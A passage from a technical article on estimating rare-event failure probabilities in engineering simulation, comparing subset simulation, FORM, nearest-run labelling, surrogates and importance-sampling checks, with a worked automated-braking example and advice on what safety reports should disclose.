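With fixed levels, the analyst can also split drives in progress. When a simulated drive first becomes a near miss, the analyst saves the simulator's state and continues from it 50 times with new random disturbances. If 20 of 1,000 drives become near misses, this gives 1,000 continuations, of which about five end in a collision. Splitting works only if the drive is still partly random after the near miss. If the initial speeds and positions determine the whole drive, all 50 continuations are identical.

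Severity levels can also cause an estimate to miss a type of failure. Suppose half the collisions happen because the camera never detects a pedestrian, so the car drives on normally until the impact, with no near miss beforehand. In the example above, 95% of first batches would contain none of these collisions, and walks that start from near misses would seldom reach them. The typical estimate would be half the true probability. A continuous margin, such as the smallest gap to the pedestrian, would show these drives getting closer to a collision.

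### When g leads the samples to the wrong region

A continuous g gives a complete ranking, but the ranking may favour the wrong failures. Breitung published a set of counterexamples in 2019. One has two independent causes of failure, u₁ ≥ 4 and u₂ ≥ 5, and g is the smaller of two margins:

- The margin for u₁ is 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ from there on.
- The margin for u₂ is 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ from there on.

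The true failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from u₁. But the margin for u₂ falls steeply at first, so samples with a large u₂ rank well early on. With batches of 1,000, the second threshold is about 0.27. An input gets below it if u₂ exceeds 2.33 (probability one in a hundred) or u₁ exceeds 3.73 (one in ten thousand). On average, only one of the 100 samples that start the next walks has u₁ above 3.73. If the algorithm loses that sample, it will probably miss the main failure region and give an estimate near Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low.

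*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) reports 10,000 runs of subset simulation on this function, with 500 samples per batch. The average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly right. Most runs gave estimates that were far too low, but the few that kept the main region gave estimates high enough to correct the average. An analyst who runs the method once will therefore probably get an estimate that is far too low, and a benchmark that reports only averages would not show this problem.

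To address this, they divide standard normal space into bins, each containing a set of directions from the origin, and give each bin its own threshold so that samples in different bins do not compete.

| Method, 500 samples per batch | Runs | Average estimate | Typical error of one estimate, as a factor | Relative spread | Relative spread of plain Monte Carlo with as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
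| Subset simulation | 4,527 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 78 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Two bins that separate the failure regions | 4,816 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Two bins, one holding the main region and half the other | 5,093 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 76 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Ordinary subset simulation was slightly worse than plain Monte Carlo here. With 4,000 samples per batch, its typical error fell to a factor of 5, while well-chosen bins reduced the error to a factor of 1.5. The bins help only if they separate the regions, and the analyst may not know in advance how to choose bins that do. With ten inputs, one bin for each combination of signs means 1,024 bins, each of which needs enough samples to estimate its own threshold. Kanjilal and Bect tested the method only with two inputs.

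Losing a failure region does not always lower the estimate. For g = β²/2 − |u₁u₂|, which has four equally important regions, Breitung found that only 9 of 50 runs reached all four, and expected this to cause underestimates. Kanjilal and Bect ran the same kind of function 10,000 times, with 1,000 samples per batch, and the average estimate was 8% above the reference value. The regions are identical, so when samples leave one, the others receive correspondingly more. With bins, samples reached all four regions, but the probability estimate became slightly less precise.

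Rewriting g can also make the ranking misleading, even when the failure set stays the same. Breitung takes a system that fails when u₁ > 5 or u₂ < −4. With the margins 5 − u₁ and 4 + u₂, subset simulation gives about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. He then replaces the second margin with the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−2(u₂ + 4))) − 0.5 and reports 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The printed formula should not cause this drop. The curve never exceeds 0.5, so it is the smaller margin from the start and the samples move correctly towards u₂ = −4.

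Multiplying the curve by 20 does not move the failure surface, but it does produce the error. A sample then enters the lowest tenth if u₁ is above about 1.28 or u₂ is below about −3.6, and a batch of 500 contains on average only 0.08 samples with u₂ that low. Scaling both margins to 1 at the origin raises this average to 0.6, still too few to rely on. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that normalising cannot remove the effect of a nonlinear change.

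Breitung's main objection is that someone who uses only subset simulation cannot tell when it has gone wrong. He recommends searching for the design points instead, but that search can fail on the same functions. In another of his examples, the nearest failure point is 4.26 from the origin, behind a ridge in g. Vořechovský reports that standard gradient searches miss it and end at a point 5.26 from the origin, which gives a first-order estimate about 150 times too low. Subset simulation also went wrong on this example when it had fewer than several thousand runs.

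### Dividing the input space by outcome

Vořechovský's own method uses only the outcome of each run, so misleading values of g don't affect it. It chooses each new run based on all the earlier ones.

It starts with candidate points on a series of spheres around the origin. The first sphere leaves a tenth of the probability outside it, the second leaves a hundredth, and so on. With n inputs, the sphere that leaves probability p outside has about n ln(n/p) candidates. For two inputs, that is 5 on the first sphere and 29 on the sixth.

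Once a run has failed, the method adds candidates around it. These are random points whose two nearest earlier runs had different outcomes, so they probably lie close to the failure surface.

For each candidate c, the method finds the nearest earlier run s, at distance d, and computes

ψ = √(φ(c)φ(s)) × dⁿ.

The square root is an average of the two densities, and dⁿ is proportional to the volume of a region of size d. Their product is therefore a rough estimate of how much probability a run at c would classify. The method runs the model at the candidate with the highest ψ and repeats. A point far out scores low because its density is low, and a point next to an earlier run scores low because d is small. With two inputs and a single earlier run, which was safe and at the origin, ψ is proportional to d² exp(−d²/4) and is highest at d = 2.

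To estimate the failure probability, the method labels every point with the outcome of the nearest run. It then draws many random points from a ring. The ring's inner radius is the distance to the nearest point labelled as a failure, and its outer radius is large enough to leave out only negligible probability. The estimate is the probability of the ring times the share of its points labelled as failures. In the wavy-circle problem, the ring starts at distance 3 and contains 1.1% of the probability. About 23% of that probability lies in the failure set, which gives a failure probability of 0.0026.

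Labelling a point requires no model run, so the analyst can use millions of points and make the sampling error tiny. The published error bands show only this sampling error and leave out errors in the labels, which are usually the larger problem.

### Test problems and run counts

| Problem with two inputs | True failure probability | Runs needed | Results of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavy circle with seven nearest points | 0.0026 | about 70 | FORM gives 0.00135 |
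| Nearest failure behind a ridge | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 40 | Gradient search gives 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Four surfaces that meet at corners | 0.0022 | about 80 | Several methods that use the values of g need 24 to 45 runs |
| Alternating safe and failing strips | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 60 | |
| Truss that can snap through | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | about 100 | Widened sampling needs 5,000 runs, subset simulation over 10,000 |

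The truss is the closest of these to a real engineering model. Two shallow timber bars span 10 metres and carry a random load at the joint where they meet. One bar has a random initial bend. If the load is too large, the joint snaps down below the supports. The limit state function is the joint's final height, which jumps from about 1 metre for safe runs to −1 metre for failures.

FORM found a point at distance 4.38 after 122 runs and gave a probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the true value. The failure surface roughly follows a quarter of a circle with radius 4.26, so FORM would have given only 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ even if the search had found the correct distance.

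The method can also treat "no answer" as a third outcome. It then explores the edge of the region where the solver fails and estimates the probability of landing in that region.

### Islands and extra inputs

Vořechovský also gives a problem on which his method fails. The failure set consists of 20 small islands and an outer region that extends to infinity. The true failure probability is 0.073, but the method tends to give 0.034. In the trial he shows, the method had found only eight islands after about 130 runs, and it found one more after that. If all the runs around an island are safe, the method labels the island as safe and places no further candidates there unless the spheres happen to supply one.

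The probability here is high enough that plain Monte Carlo gives an error of 10% with about 1,300 random runs, wherever the islands are. A modest random sample is therefore a useful check on any method that labels whole regions.

The method also needs more runs as the number of inputs grows. Evaluating all the candidates on the first six spheres would take 102 runs with two inputs and 621 with ten. When Vořechovský tested the method with ten inputs on a flat failure surface with a probability of 10⁻⁶, it made about 500 runs before it found a failure, and the estimate kept fluctuating afterwards. With a linear margin, HL-RF would find the design point in one step, or about 11 runs if finite differences supplied the gradient. Vořechovský regards problems with several tens to hundreds of inputs as unsolved for this kind of response.

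A later method by Gerasimov and Vořechovský connects the runs into simplices, which are triangles for two inputs and tetrahedra for three. It counts a simplex as failure if all its corners failed and as safe if all its corners were safe. The simplices with mixed corners contain the failure surface, and their total probability shows how much is still undecided. The method works best with no more than eight inputs. It can also miss a small island of failure inside a simplex whose corners are all safe.

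### Which inputs matter

FORM gives a measure of each input's importance, and Vořechovský offers a replacement for this measure that needs only pass/fail outcomes. For each sampled failure, he takes the direction to the nearest safe points, squares its components, and averages the squares over all the failures.

The new measure can capture a variable's importance that the design point misses. For g = 3 − u₁⁴/33 − u₂, the design point is (0, 3), so FORM gives u₁ no importance. But two other parts of the failure surface, near (±2.84, 1.02), are almost as close to the origin, and u₁ matters a great deal there. The new measure assigns 57% of the importance to u₁ and 43% to u₂.

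Roughness in the surface also affects the measure. One test surface is a gently sloping line with steep waves on it. FORM assigns 95% of the importance to u₂, which has to be large for the system to fail. The new measure assigns 83% to u₁, because the shortest way out of a narrow wave is along u₁. An engineer deciding which input to control would do better to halve the spread of each one in turn and recompute the failure probability.

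### Support-vector boundaries

Labelling by the nearest run produces a jagged boundary. A support vector machine draws a smoother one through the same outcomes. It labels safe runs y = 1 and failing runs y = −1, and computes

s(u) = b + ∑ αᵢyᵢ exp(−|u − uᵢ|²/(2ℓ²)),

where uᵢ are the earlier runs. Training chooses b and the weights αᵢ so that the surface s = 0 separates the two groups with the widest possible gap. Most weights become zero, and the runs that keep a positive weight, usually those closest to the boundary, are the support vectors.

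The size of a jump has no influence because the calculation uses only the labels, but the length ℓ has a large effect. If ℓ is too large, the estimated boundary can cut straight across corners and narrow failure regions, and if it is too small, each isolated failure may get its own small region.

No classifier can determine exactly where the failure boundary lies between a safe run and a failing one. If a flat failure surface lies between distances 2.9 and 3.1, the failure probability is between 0.00097 and 0.0019. Estimating it to within ±10% requires narrowing the gap from 0.2 to about 0.06, which takes two more bisections.

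In Vořechovský's comparison on the problem with four surfaces, support vector methods used 30 to 1,035 runs and gave estimates within about 4% of the exact value. The versions he lists also use the values of g, which is continuous in that problem, so the comparison does not show how well they handle jumps.

### Why interpolated surrogates struggle at a jump

A Gaussian-process surrogate (Kriging) interpolates the values of g and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. On the problem with four surfaces, two versions were accurate to within 1% after about 100 runs, so the kinks where the surfaces meet did little harm. A jump in g, however, violates the surrogate's assumption that nearby inputs have similar values.

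Suppose g is 2 on the safe side of a jump and −1 on the other, and the surrogate is fitted to one run on each side, with inputs half a standard deviation apart. Before these runs, the surrogate had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the correlation between two points at distance d is exp(−d²/2). Halfway between the runs, it predicts 0.5 with a standard error of 0.07. This is more than seven standard errors above zero, so an analyst would take the point to be safe, but the jump is equally likely to be on either side of it. For fixed settings, the standard error depends only on where the runs are, so a jump does not increase it.

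Placing runs closer to the jump can make the predictions worse. If the two runs are only 0.05 apart, the surrogate fits a slope of about −60 between them and continues it beyond them. One standard deviation away, it predicts 37 on the safe side and −36 on the failing side. Further runs correct the predictions at the sampled points, but large swings can remain between those points.

For the truss, Vořechovský fitted radial basis functions, a closely related form of interpolation, to the same runs that his own method had used successfully. The surrogate classified large safe regions as failures and gave a failure probability of about 0.8, some 30,000 times too high. The same kind of surrogate had improved the estimates on the ridge and four-surface problems, where g is continuous.

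Shortening the correlation distance reduces the swings, but then each run gives little information about nearby points, so the surrogate needs many more runs. A better solution is to model a quantity that does not jump, such as the difference between the two costs when a planner chooses between braking and swerving.

### Searching cell by cell

Optimistic optimization searches for low values of g without gradients. It divides the input space into cells, evaluates g at the centre of each, and works out the lowest value g could take in that cell. It then splits the cell where this value is lowest. Importance sampling can use the failing cells as centres and estimate the failure probability from the original outcomes.

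The search still relies on a limit on how fast g can fall. With two inputs, take a square cell with sides of 1 standard deviation and g = 2 at its centre, and suppose g falls by at most 3 per standard deviation. The corners are 0.71 away, so g could be as low as −0.12 and the search must split the cell. If one of the quarters also has g = 2 at its centre, the limit implies that g is at least 0.94 throughout that quarter, so the search discards it. If g actually jumps to −1 inside that quarter, the search has discarded a real failure region.

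Some versions do not need the limit in advance, but they still assume that g changes gradually near its lowest points. With a pass/fail response, the search cannot distinguish between safe cells of the same size, so it becomes a grid search.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs from g | Number of inputs | Runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | Pass or fail | Any | 100/P for 10% error | Regions too rare for the number of runs |
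| Widened sampling | Pass or fail | A few | About 2,300 for P = 0.0026 with two inputs | Small regions near the origin |
| Subset simulation | A ranking with few ties | Many | Thousands to tens of thousands | Regions whose approaches rank badly |
| Subset simulation with bins | A ranking, and bins that separate the regions | Tested with two | 2,000 to 74,000 | Regions that share a bin with one that ranks better |
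| Labels from the nearest run | Pass or fail | Up to about ten | 40 to 100 with two inputs, over 500 with ten | Islands among safe runs |
| Simplices | Pass or fail | Up to eight | Few, by design | Islands inside a safe simplex |
| Support-vector boundary | Pass or fail | A few | 30 to about 1,000 with two inputs | Regions without a failing run |
| Gaussian process | Values without jumps | A few | About 100 with two inputs | Failures beyond a jump; it can also invent some |
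| Optimistic optimization | A limit on how fast g falls | A few | Grows exponentially with the number of inputs | Failures beyond a jump inside a discarded cell |

Plain Monte Carlo is the only method left for a pass/fail simulator with a hundred inputs, so having the simulator also output a usable margin may save far more computation than any change to the sampling.

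## Choosing a method and checking the reported probability

If 100/P runs are affordable, plain Monte Carlo is the best choice for any failure surface. For rarer failures or slower models, the choice depends on what the model makes available:

| Available from the model | Irregularity | Inputs | Affordable runs | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of a small network or forest | Kinks, flat cells | Up to about ten | Practically unlimited | Integer programming to find all dominating points, then sampling around them |
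| Gradients of a large network | Kinks | Hundreds | 10⁵ or more | Many adversarial attacks to find centres, or gradient-guided sampling |
| Continuous margin | A few kinks | Up to some tens | Hundreds to thousands | Design-point search from many starts, then sampling around every point found |
| Continuous margin and a log of decisions | Jumps between a few known decisions | Up to some tens | The same for each decision | A separate search for each decision |
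| Margin that can only rank runs | Flat regions, jumps | Many | Thousands to tens of thousands | Subset simulation, repeated several times |
| Pass/fail response | Jump at the failure surface | Up to about ten | 50 to 500 | Labels from the nearest run |
| Pass/fail response | Jump at the failure surface | Many | 100/P | Plain Monte Carlo |

Having the equations matters most, because proving that no failure region was missed requires them. Methods that don't provide this proof leave some doubt, which the checks below can reduce.

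Subset simulation is the usual choice when there are many inputs. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) reports that it drastically outperformed plain Monte Carlo over 100 independent runs in a high-dimensional test. The g in that test was linear, so it ranked the samples perfectly by closeness to failure. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) notes that the standard algorithm assumes the intermediate failure sets gradually take on the shape of the final one. A jump in g can violate this assumption.

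### A braking rule with a known answer

A car approaches a stopped truck at speed V, which is normally distributed with mean 13 metres per second and standard deviation 2. The camera detects the truck at distance D, which is independent of V and normally distributed with mean 45 metres and standard deviation 10. The car starts braking 26 metres from the truck, or at distance D if that is shorter, and slows at 8 metres per second squared. If D is zero or less, the car never brakes. Failure means hitting the truck at 5 metres per second or more.

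The rule simplifies a model with three sensors and a reaction delay from *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025). If b is the distance at which braking starts, the impact speed is √(V² − 16b), or zero if V² is less than 16b. The impact speed saturates at both ends, at zero in about 99.9% of drives and at V if the car never brakes.

In standard normal space, let u₁ = (V − 13)/2 and u₂ = (45 − D)/10, so that larger values are more dangerous. At 21 metres per second or more (u₁ ≥ 4), the car fails even if the brake triggers at 26 metres. At lower speeds, down to 5 metres per second, it fails if recognition comes too late, which means

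u₂ ≥ h(u₁) = 3.6 − 0.325u₁ − 0.025u₁².

Numerical integration then gives the exact probability:

P = Φ(−4) + ∫ φ(t) Φ(−h(t)) dt, taken from t = −4 to 4,

which is 0.000032 + 0.000373 = 0.000404. Late recognition accounts for 92% of it.

### The first-order answer

With g = 5 minus the impact speed, the search can't leave the origin, because the impact speed is zero at and around the origin. The analyst therefore removes the cap and uses g = 25 − V² + 16b, which has the same failure set but no plateau there.

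The search now reaches u⋆ = (4, 0) in about four steps and passes the usual convergence tests. It gives β = 4 and a failure probability of 0.000032, which is about 13 times too low. SORM gives the same number because the surface is flat there.

The error comes from the trigger threshold. At average inputs, the camera recognises the truck long before the 26-metre mark, so the gradient with respect to D is zero. The true design point is (1.22, 3.17), at a distance of 3.39 from the origin. There, the car is travelling at 15.4 metres per second and the camera recognises the truck only when it is 13.3 metres away.

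Using the wrong point also leads to bad decisions about how to reduce failures. FORM assigns all the importance to speed and predicts that halving the spread of speeds would cut the failure probability to 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, but it would only halve the probability, to about 0.0002.

### Six checks

| Check | Detects | Cannot detect | Result for the point at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples around the design point that fail | A corner or strong bending at that point | Failure regions elsewhere | 51%: passes |
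| Largest weight and effective sample size | Failures that the sampling density makes far too rare | Regions that no sample reached | Effective size about 8 instead of 180: fails |
| Independent restarts | Other local nearest points | Points that attract few starts | 3% of starts find a nearer point: fails, given enough starts |
| Method that ignores the value of g | Errors caused by a misleading g | Errors in the simulator or the input distributions | 0.00040 instead of 0.000032: fails |
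| Inputs with doubled standard deviations | Large failure regions that ordinary runs seldom reach | Small islands | 6.6% of runs fail instead of 2.3%: fails |
| Plain Monte Carlo without failures | Probabilities above about 3/N | Anything rarer | 1,000 runs: usually passes |

### Samples around the design point

About half of the samples around the design point fail if the surface is flat, but only a quarter do at a right-angled corner with two inputs. Φ(−β) is probably too high if the share that fails is well below one half, and too low if it is well above. With 1,000 samples, the share has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the braking rule's 51% is consistent with a flat surface.

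The weights give more information. If Wᵢ is the weight of sample i, counted as zero for a safe run, the effective sample size is

ESS = (∑Wᵢ)² / ∑Wᵢ².

*Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), a study of financial losses, records the effective sample size and the largest weight's share of the total, because a few extreme samples can dominate an estimate that is unbiased in theory. The effective size of 1,000 samples is about 180 for a flat surface at β = 4.

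In the braking example, a typical batch of 1,000 samples around (4, 0) has an effective size of about 8, and a single sample contributes about a third of the estimate. That sample comes from the edge of the late-recognition region, which touches the region the analyst knows. The estimate is typically about 0.00006, which is still far too low, but the analyst can tell from the weights that something is wrong.

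*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives a finer test of the weights, which fits a standard heavy-tailed distribution to the largest weights (about 95 for 1,000 samples). If the fitted shape parameter exceeds 0.7, the estimate is likely to be unstable.

### Why a small coefficient of variation proves little

The coefficient of variation is the standard error divided by the estimate. It follows directly from the effective sample size:

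(coefficient of variation)² = 1/ESS − 1/N,

so reporting both adds no evidence. They measure only how much the samples differ from one another, so neither can reveal a failure region that no sample reached, such as the one at −3.2 in the earlier one-input example. The braking example gave a warning only because its two regions touch.

Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, tested the effective sample size on a target density with five separate peaks. With one sampling density on each peak, it was 79% of the number of samples. With all five sampling densities on the same peak, it was still 73%, although the samples missed the other four peaks. A second measure, the reciprocal of the largest weight's share, improved from 20% to 54%.

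One proposal is to count the distinct sampling densities instead. This count was five in the first case and one in the second. It reveals duplicate centres but not the number of undiscovered peaks.

The sample size that importance sampling needs also depends on the failures it misses. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn that estimating the variance from the samples is an inherently unreliable test of convergence. They show that the required sample size is roughly exp(L), where L is the average of ln(W/P) over true failures. In the braking example, sampling around (4, 0) gives exp(L) ≈ 17,000. The same formula gives 1/P ≈ 2,500 for plain Monte Carlo, so by this measure importance sampling around the wrong point is worse than plain Monte Carlo. The 17,000 is only a rough guide, because the formula is sharp only when ln W varies little from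 failure to failure.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the estimate converges exactly when the weight of a typical true failure, divided by NP, tends to zero. Whenever another method finds a failure, the analyst can therefore check the estimate by computing the weight that failure would have had in the original batch. A failure at (1.22, 3.17) would have had a weight of about 22, roughly 360 times the sum of all the weights in the typical batch, so finding that one failure is enough to reject the estimate.

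Missing a failure region sometimes matters less. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) describes a case in which about 1,000 samples almost certainly miss a second failure region, and the estimate is 46% too low. The paper calls this arguably acceptable because the order of magnitude is right. But an analyst can't tell from those samples whether the estimate is too low by 46% or by a factor of 13.

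### Looking for failures elsewhere

A search on the braking rule finds the nearer design point only if it starts where recognition comes less than 26 metres from the truck. Only 2.9% of random inputs meet this condition, so 20 restarts have a 56% chance of all ending at β = 4. A 95% chance of finding the nearer point takes about 103 restarts. With the capped impact speed, restarts would be almost useless, because only about one random start in 1,400 lets the search move at all. The analyst should therefore report how many searches never left their starting point.

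If the first method relies on the value of g, the second must not, because the same g can mislead both a design-point search and subset simulation, as in Breitung's counterexamples. With two inputs, the analyst can follow rays outward from the origin and use only pass/fail outcomes to find the distance r at which each ray enters the failure set. The probability beyond that distance is exp(−r²/2), and averaging this over all directions gives the failure probability.

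For the braking rule, 36 rays spaced 10 degrees apart give an estimated failure probability of 0.00040, and the shortest distance to failure along any of them is 3.39. This takes about 180 runs if each ray gets one run at distance 6, plus eight bisections if that run fails. The method assumes that a ray stays in the failure set once it enters, and the number of rays needed grows quickly with the number of inputs.

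One check is to multiply every input's standard deviation by s and count the failures. If the failure set is the half-space that FORM assumes, the failure probability rises to Φ(−β/s), whatever the number of inputs. For β = 4 and s = 2, that is 2.3%, or 23 failures in 1,000 runs. The braking rule produces about 66 failures. About two thirds of them occur below 21 metres per second, where FORM predicts none, so the inputs of the failed runs also reveal the cause. Reweighting the same runs estimates the failure probability at the original standard deviations with a relative error of about 23%, compared with 157% for 1,000 plain Monte Carlo runs.

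With many inputs, the weights become useless, but the failure count is still useful if interpreted differently. Doubling the standard deviations of 100 inputs moves a typical sample from distance 10 to distance 20, and failures that far out may contribute nothing to the actual probability. An excess of failures is therefore a reason to search near them, but it does not yet prove that the estimate is too low.

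If each run fails with probability P, the chance that N independent runs contain no failure is (1 − P)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives P ≈ 3/N, because ln 20 ≈ 3. If 1,000 runs contain no failure, the failure probability is therefore below 0.003 with 95% confidence. For the braking rule, 1,000 runs have a 67% chance of containing no failure, a result consistent with both FORM's wrong estimate and the correct one. Ten thousand runs would contain about four failures, while FORM's estimate implies only 0.3.

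The bound applies only to independent runs with inputs drawn from the original distribution. If 1,000 samples drawn around a design point contain no failure, 0.003 bounds the failure probability under that sampling density, not P. Runs that return no answer should count as failures, and a single one raises the bound from 3/N to 4.7/N.

### The corrected estimate

With both design points known, the analyst draws 500 samples around each and weights them by the mixture density. The expected value of the resulting estimate is the exact probability, 0.000404, and its relative error is about 9%. Adding the two first-order estimates gives 0.000377, which is only 7% too low. The mixture sampling needs no more runs than the faulty batch, and most of the additional effort goes into searching for the second point.

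### Building in a margin

When the simulator is too slow for sampling, the analyst may have to use a fast surrogate and make its estimate deliberately pessimistic. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, reviews ways to do this. One is to compare the surrogate with the real model on n test inputs and then lower the surrogate's g by the largest overestimate found. With 95% confidence, the shifted surrogate is still too optimistic on a set of inputs with a probability of at most about

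(6/n) ln(20n).

The safe conclusion from this kind of bound is that the failure probability P is at most the shifted surrogate's estimate plus the probability of the remaining set. Bousquet derives from it that the shifted surrogate overestimates P if the remaining set is no more probable than failure, but a set that probable could contain every failure. Reducing the remaining set's probability to one in a million takes about 130 million runs of the real model, more than plain Monte Carlo needs to estimate a probability that small to within 10%.

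Bousquet's own tests with small neural networks show the problem at much higher probabilities:

| True probability | Inputs | Average "upper bound" | Share of bounds that were too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.112 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.138 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.031 | 21% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.0028 | 18% |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.0062 | 34% |

In the last row, the average bound is six times too high, yet a third of the individual bounds are too low. A larger average margin doesn't help if the surrogate sometimes misses the failure region.

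Bounds are more dependable when they rely on known properties of the model itself, such as the monotonicity that Arief and colleagues assume. For monotone models with a true probability of 0.0001, Bousquet lists a bound of 0.0002 after 200 runs with three inputs, and 0.0006 after 250 runs with five. With six inputs and a true probability of 0.001, 300 runs gave a bound of 0.012. These bounds are certain if the model is monotone, but Bousquet considers this difficult to establish for most real models.

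### Estimates in a published safety argument

The approval of BMW's first Level 3 system relied on the framework of Werling and colleagues. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour, and the driver need not watch the road. Simulated probabilities are central to the framework, but it does not use FORM. For each dangerous scenario, engineers fit distributions to the traffic and sensor data, simulate the car's reaction and compute the probability of injury.

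In Werling and colleagues' main example, another vehicle partly blocks the lane. Plain Monte Carlo with 100,000 samples gives an injury probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, with a 95% interval of ±1.1 × 10⁻⁵. At 0.02 encounters per hour, this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, roughly ten times the permitted total. They therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe the actual car.

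Pass/fail counting would give a wider interval than this one. At this probability, 100,000 runs would produce only five or six injuries, so the estimate would have a relative error of about 42%. Averaging each collision's injury probability instead reduces the error to about 10%.

The simulation is fast because it uses simple formulas for braking instead of the car's software. Under the framework, importance sampling or splitting is "imperative" for runs with the real software. The checks on missed regions then become necessary, although engineers do rerun some of the samples on the actual vehicle and compare the results as a safeguard.

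Werling and colleagues estimate a single component's failure probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), so the estimate for a sensor that never fails in 1,000 trials is about 0.001. This estimate is an average over plausible values, and the 95% upper bound is three times as high. For three sensors that miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, the estimates are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If the car brakes whenever at least two of them detect the pedestrian, and their errors are independent, its estimated probability of failing to brake is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to support the same estimate.

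Most of that evidence comes from the independence assumption. If fog blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the failure probability would be at least 10⁻⁴, but 1,000 trials would probably include no such failure. Werling and colleagues recommend modelling common causes explicitly when the design reveals them, but say the strength of the dependence is hard to estimate because failures are rare. They also acknowledge that developers may have overlooked whole scenarios, and rely on monitoring the customer fleet to find them.

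### What to disclose

A reader can't judge a failure probability without knowing how the analyst searched for failures. A report should therefore give:

- *The definition of g*, including every cap, default value and smoothing step, and whether g = 0 counts as failure. In the braking example, the cap on the impact speed decides whether the search can start.
- *The input distributions*, with any dependence between inputs and any truncation.
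- *The starts*: how many there were, how the analyst chose them, how many ended at each point and how many never moved. "All 20 searches agreed" means little if the starts all had early recognition.
- *The number of design points*, with the distance and physical meaning of each, and whether the search ended with a proof or because time ran out.
- *The samples*: their number, the sampling density, the share that failed, the largest weight and the effective sample size.
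- *The total number of runs*, including the search, training and abandoned attempts. Otherwise a method that needed three days of searching can look faster than plain Monte Carlo.
- *The runs that returned no answer*, with their inputs and the failure probability both with and without counting them as failures.
- *The checks*, including those that failed and what the analyst changed afterwards. If the analyst changed g or added a design point after a failed check, the final estimate needs a fresh set of samples.
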